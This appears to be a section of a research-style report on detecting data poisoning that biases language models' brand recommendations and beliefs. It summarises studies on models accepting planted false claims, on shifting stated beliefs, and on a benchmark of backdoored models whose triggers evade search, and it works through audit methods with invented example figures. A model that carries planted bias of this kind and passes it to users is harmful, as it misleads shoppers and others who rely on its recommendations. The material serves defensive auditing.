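Models accept plausible false claims more readily than implausible ones in conversation, much as they did when Slocum and colleagues planted false claims in training. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) put six AI agents in a simulated network and told one to promote a false claim. The other five could exchange messages, search a small simulated web and keep notes. Each of the 540 claims was that some invented thing belonged to a category. Across four Qwen models, the agents accepted 97.8%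 of the most plausible claims and 82.4% of those the researchers classed as impossible. They accepted 98.1% of claims about commerce and 72.4% of claims about mathematics.

The commercial claims were false statements of fact rather than preferences, but a recommendation can depend on such a claim. Yu and colleagues describe a real case in which paid services posted many promotional articles online about a smart wristband that did not exist, and several AI assistants recommended it as a top choice. A shopper could have discovered the problem by trying to find the product. If the wristband had existed but been mediocre, the same articles would have been much harder to refute.

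In the simulated network, a general reminder to think independently lowered the agents' acceptance of the false claim from 84.4% to 79.7%, while sending every agent a correction of that specific claim lowered it to 27.8%. Sending the correction required someone to know first which claim was false.

Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, found that some facts are easier to shift than judgements. They exposed six models to up to four rounds of false arguments and recorded how often the models avoided switching from a right answer to a wrong one. On average, the models avoided switching 43.5% of the time for general facts, 37.7% for judgements about whether a text was hateful, and 18.0% for medical facts.

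On average, the six models held their hate-speech judgements less well than their general facts, but only because Llama 3.3-70B and Qwen 2.5-72B held them much worse. The other four held their hate-speech judgements at least slightly better. The way the researchers chose their questions may partly explain this. They kept only those that GPT-4o answered with at least 95% confidence, which removed 44% of the hate-speech questions and 14% of the general ones. This took out many of the judgements on which a model would be close to evenly split, and those should be the easiest to change.

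Models' stated views on moral and political questions can also shift a lot. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 changed its stated position on 54.7% of moral and safety questions after ten rounds of debate. Grok 4 changed its position on 27.2% of political questions after reading long texts. The study had no comparable set of factual questions, so it can't show whether answers to those would have changed less.

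### Comparing models

An auditor who doubts a model's recommendation of HP can test whether HP's name affects its answer more than it affects a comparable model's. The best comparison is a copy trained on the same data without the suspect text. Few people outside the developer could train that copy, and repeating pretraining for a large model would be very expensive.

An earlier version of the model is easier to get, but a change between versions doesn't prove poisoning, because ordinary post-training also shifts brand recommendations.

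A suspicious answer can also be compared with answers from other developers' models. When Parikh asked models to recommend an AI assistant, Anthropic's models recommended Claude 92% of the time, while other companies' models recommended it 15% of the time. The gap shows a bias without anyone having to decide which assistant is best, but it doesn't show the cause. This method would miss poisoned data that reached every developer through the same public web pages, because all the models would then have the same bias.

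An auditor without a second model can look for preferences that contradict each other. If each brand had a single overall strength, the log-odds between brands would add up. For example, if a model's log-odds are −0.2 for Citroen over Peugeot and −0.1 for Peugeot over Renault, they should be about −0.3 for Citroen over Renault. If the model gives +0.8 instead, something has affected that one comparison. Poison like that used by Graf and colleagues, which compared only Citroen and Renault, might cause such a contradiction. Poison that praised Citroen against every rival would shift all of Citroen's comparisons together and cause no contradiction. Clean models may also be inconsistent, and this test appears not to have been tried on poisoned ones.

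### Swapping the names

Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, developed a way to separate the effect of a brand's name on rankings from that of its product. They gave four models five product pages to rank and changed only the names on one page. Over 24 shopping questions, that page's average rank was 3.21 under its real brand and 3.65 under an invented one, where 1 is best. The real name raised the page by an average of 0.44 positions, though nobody had deliberately poisoned the models.

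An auditor who swaps a real brand for an invented one should expect a gap even in a clean model. A large gap between two established rivals would be a better reason for suspicion. When Monaco and colleagues put the names of a better-known and a lesser-known rival on the same page, the ranks differed by only 0.05 positions, which was not statistically significant.

The amount of product information in the prompt matters too. In *Incumbent Advantage*, models always chose a known brand over unknown ones when the specifications were identical. But the study estimates that an unknown brand would win half the time if its customer rating were only 0.075 stars higher. Across the experiments, price, ratings and reviews explained 82.4% of the variation in rankings, and the brand explained 1.2%.

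If a planted preference behaves like these ordinary ones, it will show most clearly when the products are nearly equal. An auditor should therefore test close matches, and a buyer can weaken the preference by giving the model detailed specifications. Those specifications need to come from a reliable source, because in the same study, adding authority claims such as invented clinical evidence to an unknown brand's description let it beat the known brand in 73.3% of trials.

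Another option is to ask the same question in several languages, as Waight and colleagues did with political questions. Poison written only in English may affect English answers most. But a clean model may also recommend different brands in Italian and English because different brands are sold in the two markets, so this test also needs a clean model for comparison.

### How many answers an auditor needs

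Recommendations vary even when nobody has changed the model. *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026) repeated 50 shopping prompts 30 times within a day in each of four setups. The sets of recommended brands overlapped by 0.50 to 0.61 between repeats, where 1 means identical sets. Superficial rewording of the prompts lowered the overlap by another 0.21 to 0.32. More reasoning effort did not make the recommendations steadier, as it changed the overlap between repeats by at most 0.015.

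An auditor should use many wordings instead of repeating one prompt. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for such audits, reports a study of 250 questions in which five runs each gave a reliability of 0.96, where 1 is perfect. Further repeats of the same questions would have added little.

Small shifts are still hard to detect. If two models each favour a brand about half the time, an auditor needs roughly 2,200 independent answers from each for a 3-percentage-point difference to reach two standard errors. A shift of about that size remained in Graf and colleagues' largest models after tuning. Reading the models' probabilities removes the sampling noise, but many commercial services don't provide them.

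### Two backup vendors

Suppose a company asks an assistant to choose between two online backup vendors, Alder and Birch, and suspects that poisoned text has biased the model towards Alder. An auditor writes two offers, one cheap and one with better support, and asks the model to choose. The auditor then swaps the vendors' names and asks again, showing the offers in both orders each time to balance out any preference for the first one listed.

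Let q be the log-odds of choosing the cheap offer when the names have no effect, and n the advantage of Alder's name over Birch's. The log-odds of the cheap offer are q + n when Alder makes it and q − n when Birch does. Half the difference between the two results is n, and their average is q. With invented results for the current model and an earlier version, this gives:

| | Earlier model | Current model |
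|---|---|---|
| Chooses the cheap offer when it comes from Alder | 74% | 80% |
| Chooses the cheap offer when it comes from Birch | 68% | 60% |
| Pull of the cheap offer (q) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Advantage of Alder's name (n) | 0.15 | 0.49 |

Both models favor the cheap offer equally, but the advantage of Alder's name has more than tripled. In the current model, the name alone multiplies the odds by about 1.6. This increase is a reason to investigate, though ordinary post-training or real news about Alder could have caused the same change.

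The auditor next asks the model what matters in a backup service and how much, first without naming the vendors and then with their names. The scores below are out of 10:

| Criterion | Alder | Birch | Weight without names | Weight with names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 6 | 8 | 40% | 20% |
| Speed of restoring files | 7 | 8 | 40% | 20% |
| Customer support | 9 | 6 | 20% | 60% |

Birch wins by 7.6 to 7.0 with the first set of weights, but Alder wins by 8.0 to 6.8 with the second. The company can check the prices against written quotes and measure the restore speeds, and it may find that every score is fair. The bias is in the weights, which changed once the model was given the names.

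This test would miss poison that taught the model to value customer support in every backup service, because the weights would be the same both times. The company can also protect itself from that by choosing its own weights before asking the assistant anything. It then has to trust the assistant only for the scores, most of which it can check.

### Finding a name that nobody suspects

In all these tests, the auditor already knows which name to investigate. The closest evidence on searching for an unknown one comes from *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of about 800 deliberately poisoned models. Most contain backdoors, but one group was trained to write negatively about Elon Musk whenever a prompt concerned him. *ToxScreen* calls Musk's name the trigger, but ordinary users would get the planted answers just by asking about him, so the attack closely resembles untriggered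 poisoning.

The researchers added the poison during fine-tuning, where it made up 1% to 10% of the examples, usually 10%. That is a far larger share than an outsider could expect to add to pretraining data. They also included matched prompts about other subjects with neutral answers, which taught the models to be negative only about Musk. They did not test steering in favour of anyone.

For six models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, each at its strongest setting, 55% to 100% of the answers that discussed Musk were negative about him. On prompts that didn't mention him, the rate was at most 3%. An auditor who thought to ask about Musk would quickly see the negativity, but would still need to know how negative a clean model is about him.

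Hughes and colleagues describe the attack as invisible to searches that try one token after another if the auditor doesn't already suspect Musk. Their most successful search tested about 24,000 random tokens and ranked them by how strongly each produced the unwanted behaviour. Across all types of attack, the planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases. But the researchers had added the trigger to the list, and a real auditor would have to think of it. Three methods that used the model's gradients to construct a trigger never found the planted one.

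One possible warning sign was that the poisoned models' TruthfulQA scores differed by up to 10% from those of matching models fine-tuned without the poison. Models steered against a person or towards general negativity tended to score higher. An auditor would need a matching clean model to see the difference, and Hughes and colleagues assume a defender won't have one. A pretraining attack, in which poison makes up a much smaller share of the data, might not change the score at all.

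A more practical search would start with the names that someone has a motive to promote or attack. Parikh covered 42 product categories in 102 models within eleven days, so testing the main brands in each category is feasible. The same approach could cover politicians and governments, but it would be much less likely to find a false opening year for a village school, because nobody could list every obscure fact in advance. If someone asked about the school, a single local record could show whether the answer was correct, whereas an auditor testing a brand would still have to decide how much favouritism is normal.
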